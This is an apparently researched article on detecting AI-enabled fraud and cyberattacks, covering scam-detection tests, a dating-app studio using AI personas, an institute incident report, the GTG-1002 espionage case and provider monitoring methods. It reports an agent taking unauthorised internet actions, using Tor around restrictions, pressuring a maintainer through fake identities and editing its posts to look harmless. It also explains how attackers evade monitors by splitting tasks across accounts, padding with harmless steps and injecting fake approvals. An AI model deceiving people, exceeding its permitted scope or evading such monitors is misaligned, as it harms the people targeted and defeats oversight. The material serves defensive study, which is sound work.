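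The five models' intervention rates ranged from 0% to 96.3% of scams. None explicitly endorsed an unsafe action, so a test for bad advice alone would have passed the model that never intervened. Some models raised an alarm for the wrong reason, and others identified the problem but took no protective action. The strong commercial models had particular trouble with contacts who didn't control the property. Four of the five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the range is a poor guide to what current models can do.

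Xu and colleagues also gave each model the complete conversations at once, which helped some models but not others. Both versions included earlier messages, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a detector gains over judging each message alone.

The renter's and contact's lines were fixed in advance, which made the comparison between models fair but meant that the scammer never adapted to a warning. Simulations with two LLMs let the scammer adapt. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analyses 18,648 such dialogues, in which one model escalates its manipulation and another, playing the victim, tries to recognise it. Because the victim is also a model, a detector that works on its replies may not work as well on a person's.

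### Dating apps with 4,700 AI personas

Reading a whole conversation doesn't help if the conversation contains no evidence of the fraud. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio, labelled GTG-15001, that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Users had a quota of messages and matches and bought more with in-app coins.

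Claude produced about 2.36 million messages for the personas in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each person. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, so that suspicious users could interact with a real person. The feed had about three AI personas for every real person, and users couldn't tell them apart.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. According to Anthropic, the deception and how the studio made money were "not visible from inside any exchange". An app that openly offered AI companions could produce the same 94 messages. The studio committed fraud by telling users that the personas were human and charging them to keep talking, but the advertising and payments were not part of the chat.

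In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but the model still replied in character. A monitor that read this reasoning might have flagged some of those conversations, but most would have needed other evidence. An investigator could compare the app's advertising with the model's instructions, or notice that the same software was behind thousands of supposedly separate people. Anthropic found the AI personas and records of how the apps hid features from app-store reviewers, but it doesn't report how the investigation began.

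### The open-source maintainer

An agent can also start deceiving people without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which the institute tested seven models on a hacking challenge in simulated computer networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some of them directed at real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

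In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

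The conditions differed from ordinary use because the institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the model providers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. The institute's technical paper, which the software developer Willison quotes on his blog, does not establish how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers the same events, but the institute declined the magazine's interview requests, so its own account remains the main evidence.

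A filter that read the fake identities' messages one at a time would probably have found little to flag. The agent was trying to get a code change approved, and people ask maintainers for that every day. It didn't need to request a password or link to a copied sign-in page. A conversation-level detector could have detected the growing pressure, but unless it linked the accounts, it might have counted them as several independent supporters, which would have made the proposal look more trustworthy. The age of the accounts, their connections to each other, the edits to earlier posts and the code itself would have been better evidence.

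Some of the agent's other messages would have given a filter more evidence of an attack. It sent people files through an online transfer service and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. A malware scanner might have caught those files whatever the message said. One member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a sandbox, where it could do no damage.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, through an alert about data leaving a test machine. The agent had been using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and quickly found the proposed code change. They stopped every run within an hour and spent the following hours and days checking the full set of runs for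 similar behaviour.

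## Why harmless-looking steps have to be judged together

AISI's staff knew which agents to review because they had started the runs themselves. A model provider has to find the malicious sessions among all its users' sessions, and the individual steps may do little to identify them. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

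### How GTG-1002 divided the work

The attackers built a harness that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a system for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude sub-agents. The harness stored the overall plan, collected the results and selected the next job, so a sub-agent could do its job without being told its purpose. The attackers also claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. According to Anthropic, each job looked legitimate on its own.

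Claude spent two to six hours on one database theft. It logged in with a stolen password, mapped the database, extracted scrambled passwords and identified the accounts with the most privileges. It then created its own account so it could get back in, downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take.

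Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic's shorter announcement of the case puts the number of important human decisions at perhaps four to six per intrusion campaign. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. (The announcement at first gave the rate as thousands per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

Anthropic writes that eventually "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". This suggests a stateful monitor, but the company hasn't described one. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, but this is their interpretation, and Anthropic doesn't say so in its report.

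Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress in December 2025 that Anthropic runs several detection systems, including classifiers for hacking and YARA rules, which search data for set patterns. One of these systems, which he didn't identify, triggered a human investigation within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. His testimony is printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

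A classifier or a YARA rule that checks each request separately can catch a long attack without combining evidence across requests, because it has many chances to flag one. If such a monitor flags only one malicious request in 1,000, its chance of raising at least one flag over 3,000 malicious requests is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. But the risk of a false flag also grows with the number of requests an honest customer sends. If the monitor wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, a customer who sends 3,000 harmless requests has about a 26% chance of being flagged at least once.

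So the detection of GTG-1002 doesn't prove that a monitor has to judge steps together, but Graham's testimony describes evidence that only a longer record could contain. The attackers split the work across many accounts, and the parts formed a malicious pattern when put together. They also kept Chinese working hours, stopped for lunch and took Chinese national holidays off. Anthropic used the working hours to help identify them.

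### Doubts about the report

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's computers, that other organisations can use to check whether the same intruder has been in their systems. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports the same complaint from the security expert Kevin Beaumont, and quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the affair a "marketing stunt". Graham later told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Anthropic had taken steps to share technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. Organisations outside that group still had no indicators to look for in their records.

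Other critics doubted that Claude had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the incident looked like "a hybrid model", with the AI coordinating work under human direction. Jonathan Allon of the security company Palo Alto Networks called it a "bog standard attack", according to Information Age. Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Murray suggests that this may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. Another expert quoted by Live Science thought some details did "ring true", including the division of the work into small tasks and the need to correct invented findings.

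For detection, it matters little whether Claude did 90% of the work or half. Anthropic would have received much the same series of requests if a person had chosen every job and Claude had only carried them out. It matters more whether the requests looked harmless, but outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's description because the report doesn't reproduce the requests.

Some of the jobs it lists, such as testing passwords and moving from one computer in a network to the next, look harmless only by a generous standard. Security testers ask an agent to do these things, but most customers don't, so such a request is weak evidence of an attack. A monitor can combine weak evidence from several requests, but a request that is equally common in honest and malicious work provides no evidence to combine.

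### Adding up weak evidence

The arithmetic is easiest with odds, meaning the probability that a session is malicious divided by the probability that it is harmless. The odds before the monitor has examined any steps are the prior odds, which come from the base rate. Each step then has a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the step in a malicious session ÷ probability of the step in a harmless session

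If the steps are independent of one another, the monitor multiplies:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × … × ratioₙ

As an invented example, suppose that about one session in 100,000 is malicious, and that 30% of the steps in malicious sessions are mildly suspicious, such as a search for "IBAN", compared with 20% in harmless ones. Each suspicious step then has a ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.20, or 1.5. For now, the table counts only the suspicious steps.

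| Suspicious steps on record | Odds that the session is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 8 | about 1 to 3,900 |
| 20 | about 1 to 30 |
| 29 | about 1.3 to 1 |
| 40 | about 110 to 1 |

After 29 such steps, the odds that the session is malicious are 1.3 to 1, a probability of about 56%. That would justify having a person read the session, but not closing the account. Eleven more such steps would make the case that the session is malicious very strong.

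A monitor can do this by keeping a running score instead of the whole record. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each suspicious step adds log 1.5, or about 0.41, to the score. The odds pass 1 to 1 when the score exceeds log 100,000, or about 11.5.

If the log ends after eight steps, the odds stay near 1 to 3,900, and later analysis can't recover the other 21. An attacker can get the same result by splitting the 29 steps among four accounts that the monitor can't link, so that no account has more than eight.

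A step that is equally common in attacks and in honest work has a likelihood ratio of 1, so seeing it doesn't change the odds of an attack. If an attack consisted only of such steps, and they occurred in the same combinations as in honest work, it would be impossible to recognise from those steps alone. A single observation with a ratio in the thousands can provide as much evidence as dozens of weak ones, which is why defenders set up decoys that no honest user should touch.

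The result also depends heavily on the estimated ratio. If the true ratio is 1.3 instead of 1.5, 29 steps bring the odds only to about 1 to 50, because an error that would hardly matter for one step compounds over all 29.

### Steps that depend on each other

The multiplication also assumes that each step is fresh evidence. Most steps aren't. An agent that searches a mailbox for "IBAN" will nearly always open the messages it finds, whether it works for a thief or for Dorota. Once the search is on record, the monitor should expect the opened messages, and they tell it nothing more. Each ratio therefore has to take the earlier steps into account:

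ratio for step k = P(step k | earlier steps, malicious) ÷ P(step k | earlier steps, harmless)

Here P means probability, and the vertical bar means "given". If 28 of the 29 suspicious steps come in pairs like the search and the opened messages, each pair counts as one piece of evidence, which leaves only 15 pieces. The odds then reach about 1 to 230. A monitor that multiplied by 1.5 for all 29 steps would get 1.3 to 1 and be far too confident.

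The problem can be worse when one hidden fact explains many of the steps. Scanning a network, testing passwords and moving between computers all indicate that the agent is doing security work. A few such steps can make that nearly certain, but they don't show whether anybody authorised the work. If there are 50 authorised testers for every attacker and their agents behave identically, the odds of an attack can't rise above 1 to 50, however long the record gets. GTG-1002's operators claimed to be testers, which would have fitted most of the record.

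Dependence between steps can also help the monitor. Suppose 10% of malicious sessions and 10% of harmless sessions read a confidential file, and 10% of each send an email to an outside address. Each step alone then has a ratio of 1. Suppose also that every malicious session that reads a file emails it out, while only 1% of the harmless sessions that read one send an outside email. The two steps together then have a ratio of 100, but multiplying their separate ratios would give 1. A useful detector therefore has to consider combinations of steps as well as their number.

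### A detector modelled on fraud detection

Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, modelling it on payment-fraud detection systems. Those systems rarely assess a payment on its own. They also use earlier attempts, the speed of activity and anything new, such as a login from an unfamiliar device.

At each turn, the detector computes 42 features from the session so far. Eleven of them, the trajectory features, describe how the session develops. They include a running total of tool risk, whether the risk of the tools used keeps rising, and the share of the last three turns that used a high-risk tool. Others record whether an email recipient or file path is new compared with a set of harmless sessions, and how many turns passed between when the agent first read sensitive data and when it later sent a message to an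 outside address.

Suppose an agent fetches a web page, summarises it, reads the payroll file and emails the file to an address that does not appear in the harmless sessions. At the fourth turn, the new recipient sets one flag, and the email comes one turn after the file was read. If reading files and sending email both count as high-risk, two of the last three turns used high-risk tools. A monitor that judged the fourth turn alone would have only an email with an attachment to judge.

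XGBoost turns the 42 features into a risk score. Because each of its decision trees can test several features one after another, it can learn that reading followed by sending is worse than either alone. The detector runs before the agent carries out a tool call. If the score is below a lower threshold, the call goes ahead. If it is above an upper threshold, the system blocks the call. If it is between the two, the system restricts the agent, for example by asking the user to confirm the action.

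Yu and colleagues had no public collection of labelled sessions, so they generated 12,000 from templates. The attacks follow four patterns, including moving gradually from low-risk to high-risk tools and reading several sensitive files in a row before sending the data out in a single email. The test set has 1,200 harmless and 1,200 malicious sessions. The researchers tested the detector at several points in each session, which gave about 6,000 partial sessions.

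| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall | Attack sessions stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Language model features, current turn only | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 15% | 43.0 ms |
| Language model features, last three turns | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 77% | 43.1 ms |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 92% | 4.6 ms |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Recall is lower than the share of attacks stopped because one flag at the right moment is enough to stop a session. Recall also counts the early turns of an attack, when there may be nothing suspicious to find.

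The detector takes 4.6 milliseconds on one thread of an ordinary processor, while the checks that use a language model take about 43 milliseconds on a graphics card. This speed is a practical advantage because a system that checks every tool call before it runs adds the detector's delay to each call.

The accuracy figures need more caution. The current-turn detector's recall was only 0.15, but its AUC of 0.85 indicates that it ranked most attacks above most harmless sessions. With a lower threshold, it would have caught more attacks but also raised some false alarms. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that its poor result follows from how they built the data, with the evidence spread over several turns. The experiment therefore tests detection of attacks built this way, but doesn't establish that real attacks follow the same pattern.

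The features also closely match the invented attacks. In one attack pattern, the agent reads a sensitive file and then emails it out, and one feature measures the gap between those two actions. Real attackers wouldn't choose their patterns to suit the detector. The four patterns are only two to four turns long, so the results provide little information about how well the detector works when evidence builds up over dozens of steps or several days.

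Yu and colleagues retrained the detector without each of its five feature groups in turn to find out which mattered. Leaving out the trajectory features caused the largest drop in the share of attacks stopped, from 94% to 76%, and lowered F1 from 0.81 to 0.68. F1 fell further, to 0.65, without the eight features that summarise the session's history, such as retries and denied actions. This contradicts the researchers' statement that removing any group other than the trajectory features had little effect. Since both groups draw on earlier turns, the results still support keeping a record of those turns.

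Half of the test sessions were malicious, so the precision of 0.90 is hard to apply where malicious sessions are rarer. If half of the partial sessions were malicious too, a flag multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by nine. If those odds started at 1 to 100,000, one flag would raise them to about 1 to 11,000. A provider could use the flag as one piece of evidence, but it couldn't block every flagged session.

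### When the agent's user is the attacker

Yu and colleagues built their detector to protect agents from manipulation, for instance by a web page with hidden instructions or a user who coaxes the agent into leaking a file. In GTG-1002's case, the agent was working for the attackers. The researchers didn't test that situation, so the last column of this table is an inference from how the features work.

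| Feature group | Examples | Use against an agent that works for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Suspicious keywords; attempts to override instructions | Some, if he has to trick the model into helping; little if each job is plainly worded |
| Session | Retries; denied actions; variety of tools | Carries over |
| Tool | The proposed tool; whether it fits the user's request | The mismatch test fails, because the tool does what the attacker asked |
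| Context | Untrusted web content; access to sensitive files | Limited, because his instructions don't come from a web page and the provider may not know which of a victim's files are sensitive |
| Trajectory | Rising risk; bursts; new recipients; reading followed by sending | Mostly carries over, but "new" means little for a provider whose customers all write to different people |

The detector would also have to run somewhere else. Yu and colleagues place it inside the agent's software, just before each tool call, but attackers who run their own harness, as GTG-1002 did, could leave it out. A provider could compute many of the same features from the tool calls that pass through its model. The attacked organisation could compute some from its own telemetry, such as failed logins and bursts of access, though it wouldn't have the requests that led to them.

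Retraining would be necessary in either place. In Yu and colleagues' data, any session that includes both reading a sensitive file and sending data outside is malicious. In a provider's traffic, this combination would often be legitimate, since accountants send confidential files to auditors and programmers upload private code to their employers' servers. Its likelihood ratio would therefore be lower than in the experiment.

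### Innocent coincidences in long records

Keeping a longer record can cause false alarms, because honest users also do odd things, and a longer record contains more of them. In the invented example, 20% of the steps in harmless sessions were mildly suspicious, so a harmless session of 145 steps would contain 29 suspicious steps on average. A monitor that counted only the suspicious steps would put the odds at 1.3 to 1 and flag an ordinary long session.

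The mistake is to count only the incriminating steps. Unsuspicious steps make up 70% of malicious sessions and 80% of harmless ones, so each one should multiply the odds that a session is malicious by 0.70 ÷ 0.80, or 0.875. Including the harmless session's 116 unsuspicious steps lowers its odds from 1.3:1 to about 1:4.2 million, far below the starting point.

Counting both kinds of step also slows the detection of real attacks. A malicious session of 145 steps would have about 44 suspicious ones, which leaves the odds at roughly 1 to 1,300. Reaching even odds would take about 410 steps on average, so the 29 steps in the earlier table would be 29 suspicious steps scattered through a much longer session. An agent that makes several requests a second could still complete 410 steps within minutes.

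An attacker who knows this can add harmless steps. In the example, three unsuspicious steps almost exactly cancel one suspicious step, because 1.5 × 0.875³ is about 1. Pramod and colleagues cite the DecomposedHarm benchmark, which splits harmful agent tasks into innocent-looking parts. Mixing random harmless tasks with these parts made the attacks harder to recognise.

A monitor can limit this by never letting the running score fall below its starting value. An attacker then can't offset an attack in advance with a week of harmless work. But an honest customer's good history no longer protects him either, so a run of coincidences is more likely to get him flagged. Scoring combinations of actions is another defence, because an agent that reads a file and later sends it has done both, whatever unrelated tasks it did in between.

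Giving a monitor more history without telling it what to look for may not help. Pramod and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task across several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed it, and only one that tracked the growing suspicion caught it. In tests by Brown and colleagues, a monitor flagged more harmful requests as a conversation grew from nothing to a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text), but not as it grew longer. Related evidence from other sessions continued to raise the rate at which the monitor flagged harmful requests.

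Brown and colleagues also ran into the problem of coincidences. Their monitor groups similar requests from different accounts, stores the suspicious ones and has a language model review a group once enough evidence builds up. In an early version, ambiguous requests stayed in the groups too long and caused many false alarms. The team then changed the monitor to remove duplicates, rank the stored requests by how suspicious they were and use only the highest-ranked ones as evidence. As a result, a large number of slightly odd requests is no longer enough to trigger a review.

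They compared the result with that of a monitor that reads one conversation at a time. The test campaigns were attacks on hacking exercises, each split across many accounts. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, so current models might do better at either task.

| Harmless conversations per attacking one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
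|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Related conversations together | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Related conversations together | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Judging related conversations together caught more campaigns at both levels of harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues report that this advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, but that isn't obvious from these figures. The gap was 6 to 12 percentage points with less traffic and about 11 with more. With more traffic, though, the monitor clearly had to refuse more harmless conversations to keep a high catch rate, including 4.3% of them to catch 85% of campaigns at the higher level.

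Even a ratio of 100 harmless conversations to each attacking one is optimistic. If the ratio were 100,000 to one, refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would mean refusing 1,470 of them for each attacking one.

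## Monitoring by the company that serves the model

A model provider has records of an agent's instructions and tool calls that no other observer has, and it can refuse a request before the agent acts. Providers look for misuse with classifiers on each request, probes that read the model's internal activity, summaries of an account's history, and comparisons of similar sessions from different accounts. People then investigate the most suspicious results. Most of what the public knows about these methods comes from the providers or from simulations.

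### Classifiers on each request

A request classifier takes the latest request, usually with the conversation so far, and returns a score. Depending on the score, the provider answers, refuses or stores a flag for later review. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models have safeguards that, at this stage, block prohibited work such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk.

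The main advantage of a classifier is speed. In its September report, Anthropic describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that reviewed the session the next morning could have helped the investigation but would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

Classifiers do badly when a harmful task consists of requests that honest people also make. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, named False Witness by the company, in which fraudsters posed as law firms that could recover money lost to earlier scams. They mostly asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer. Many honest businesses need the same help. Some of the accounts also requested fake bar association membership cards, which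 would have been much easier for a classifier to detect.

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder detection gets when a classifier sees only one part of a harmful task. They tested Llama Guard, a freely available safety classifier, on parts of dangerous questions and on comparable parts of questions that models normally answer. Its AUC was 0.60, not much better than chance (0.50). On jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training, it scored 0.71. Training on examples of each kind of attack raised the scores to 0.76 for the parts and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

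Classifiers also flag harmless work. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, looked for such mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers by grouping conversations by subject. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers wrongly flagged several groups of harmless conversations, including requests for help with job applications, security-related programming, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

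Anthropic has changed its classifiers since then, and the game statistics may no longer cause problems. The programming questions are a more lasting problem because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. The comparison treated Claude's ratings as correct, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers both made.

### Probes that read the model's activity

A probe is a small classifier whose input is the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text. A simple probe can use the same formula as the logistic regression filter for email, with activations in place of word features. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds little computation. It may also detect a harmful subject described in unusual wording, if the activations reflect that subject.

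Probes read a model's activations, which only somebody who runs the model can access, so Dorota's employer couldn't use a probe on the agent that attacked it. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic has expanded its probes to cover behaviour common among the riskiest accounts it banned, but they don't give the probes' error rates.

Probes may miss a dangerous task that has been split into separate parts. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues plotted the activations of Llama 3, a small open model, for different kinds of request. Jailbreaks lay near the dangerous questions that safety-trained models refuse, while the separate parts of a dangerous task lay mostly near harmless questions. The researchers did not test a trained probe, but there is a general reason to expect the same problem. If an attacker and an honest user send identical text after identical conversations, the model's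 activations are also identical, so no probe can tell them apart.

### Summaries of an account's history

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal et al., 2025) describes a method that Anthropic introduced after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Anthropic may be able to tell which from the account's other activity, but not from a single click.

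The method first uses a language model to condense each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user wanted, any effects outside the conversation, and details such as the language used. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report gives a level of harm and cites the interactions that support it.

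Suppose Dorota's attacker did everything through one account. The first stage might produce separate summaries of a notice written in an IT department's name, a reply to a payroll clerk, a login and a mailbox search. The second stage could connect them. A staff member would then read the report, check the cited interactions and look at a random sample of the others.

The monitor has also flagged activity that its instructions don't list, such as attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. A classifier trained on a fixed set of harms would be less likely to flag activity outside that set.

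Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-stage summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the interaction was harmful. These percentages measure the quality of the summaries, not how many attacks the system detects. Sumers and colleagues also compared the final harm ratings with human judgements, but they don't publish the results. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour they had found was a limited amount of advertising spam, so the system had not yet been tested much against serious attacks.

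Condensing an interaction so heavily can also remove the decisive detail. The summary "searched a mailbox" is accurate but much less useful than one that includes the word "IBAN". The second stage usually covers a single user, so an attacker with several accounts would be the subject of several reports, each covering only part of the attacker's activity.

A monitor can instead keep the original text of the most suspicious requests and discard the rest. Brown and colleagues tested this in their 2025 benchmark. A classifier scores every request, and the monitor stores each user's highest-scoring requests, up to 30. When a new request arrives, a second classifier reads the stored requests, from most to least harmful, and decides whether the user is malicious. If so, the provider refuses that user's later requests. An early suspicious request can therefore stay stored even if hundreds of harmless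 ones follow it, whereas a monitor that read only the latest requests would lose it.

The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests and measured the AUC with two different models as the judge:

| Judge | One request at a time | Stored requests together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general model | 0.71 | 0.86 |

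The history helped the larger model far more, which suggests that current models might do even better. But even at 0.86, a randomly chosen harmless user would score higher than a randomly chosen malicious one about 14% of the time. The false positive rate also rose considerably when malicious users made many harmless requests. Part of the difficulty may be that the monitor stores every user's 30 oddest requests, so the judge needs a baseline for how odd a harmless user's 30 oddest requests usually are.

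The experiment assumed that the provider could trace all of a person's requests to that person. Monitors that compare different accounts are designed to work without this assumption.

### Grouping similar sessions from different accounts

Anthropic's Clio analyzes a large sample of conversations to show what people use the model for. It has a language model describe each conversation, for example by its topic, and converts the description into an embedding, as some email filters do with words. It then groups conversations with similar embeddings and has a model write a title and summary for each group. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. Agent sessions would probably cost more to analyze because they can be much longer than ordinary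 chats.

Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex instructions to get sexually explicit role-play. A search for matching text would have missed some of these attempts, but Clio grouped them because their meanings were similar.

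This approach needs a pattern that occurs many times. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If nobody else was attempting anything like the attack on Dorota's firm, Clio would probably put it in a large group of conversations about email or invoices, where it would go unnoticed. Clio also has no record of what happens outside the conversation. Anthropic doesn't automatically act against accounts based on Clio's groups.

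When Anthropic uses Clio for research, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a language model then checks the group summaries for private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such systems, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. For safety enforcement, Anthropic switches off both protections so that it can identify the accounts responsible for misuse, and instead limits access to a small number of authorised staff.

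Clio analyses conversations in batches, but a provider that wants to stop an attack has to make comparisons as requests arrive. Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor, whose results against a single-conversation monitor appeared earlier, does this by comparing each new session with the average embedding of each existing group:

similarity = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + … + eₙcₙ

Here e is the embedding of the new session and c is the group's average. The embeddings in this example have two numbers, but real ones are much longer. A session at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a group at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.80 to a group at (1, 0). If the threshold is 0.9, the session joins the first group. If no group reached the threshold, it would start a new one. A provider with a million stored sessions in 5,000 groups would therefore make 5,000 comparisons for each request.

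A language model reviews the related sessions if the new request is suspicious, but not suspicious enough to refuse outright, or if the group has built up enough evidence. The evidence is enough when several earlier requests score above a minimum and the highest scores add up to a large enough total. For instance, if the monitor required five requests above 0.5 and a total of 2.5, five requests scoring 0.6 would trigger a review, but one scoring 0.9 and four scoring 0.1 would not.

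Because these reviews are rare, about 99% of requests in the simulations had almost no extra delay. With 100 harmless conversations for each attacking one, this monitor refused less than half as many harmless conversations as a monitor that judged each conversation separately, which had to refuse 9.01% of them to catch 85% of campaigns.

In the same setting, the measured time to detection fell to 25.4 harmful steps, from 37.2 with a single-conversation monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. The measure counts a missed campaign at its full length, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer campaigns rather than catching the same ones sooner.

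Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. One of their methods was prompt injection, planting fake approvals and classifier results for the reviewing model to read. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. It was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to get around a model's safety training tend to reuse their attempts in new accounts. But related requests sometimes ended up in different groups, which delayed a review. The team changed the monitor to check several nearby groups, but says a determined attacker can still hide evidence from it.

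### Human investigation

Automated monitors give investigators accounts or sessions to examine, but leads also come from outside the provider. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts. The investigation uncovered a much larger operation built around a supposed research institute in Israel, with copied academic work and an index that presented Russia favourably. OpenAI banned the accounts. Such investigations usually end with a ban, a report, and information for other companies or the authorities.

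Investigators can use evidence that is clear to a human reader but would be hard to specify in advance for a classifier. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia and named Date Bait, some users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The group also had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim and a "kill" value, the amount the scammers hoped to take in the final payment.

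But OpenAI also relied mainly on the scammers' own words to judge how much harm they had done. Those words suggested that the group was dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Such claims can be wrong even when users aren't trying to deceive the provider. BusinessToday's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes an Iranian operation that offered articles to online publications under invented journalists' names and appeared to exaggerate its success in internal reports.

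A provider may also learn of an operation it didn't prevent. OpenAI's February report describes a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which ChatGPT refused to do. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead despite the refusal. OpenAI might never have learned this if the user hadn't returned with those reports.

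OpenAI's published cases from 2026 mostly concern scams and influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), for example, covers two clusters of accounts that were probably from China. These cases are good evidence that investigators can connect accounts and reconstruct an operation, but weaker evidence that they can find an agent that breaks into computers, because an investigation that takes days may begin after the data is gone.

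### What 832 banned accounts had in common

In a larger study of computer misuse published by Anthropic, Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers selected those with enough detail to analyse. They summarised each account's activity and matched the actions in the summary to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations. The median account used 16 different techniques.

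The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. The study doesn't show how many points each part can contribute.

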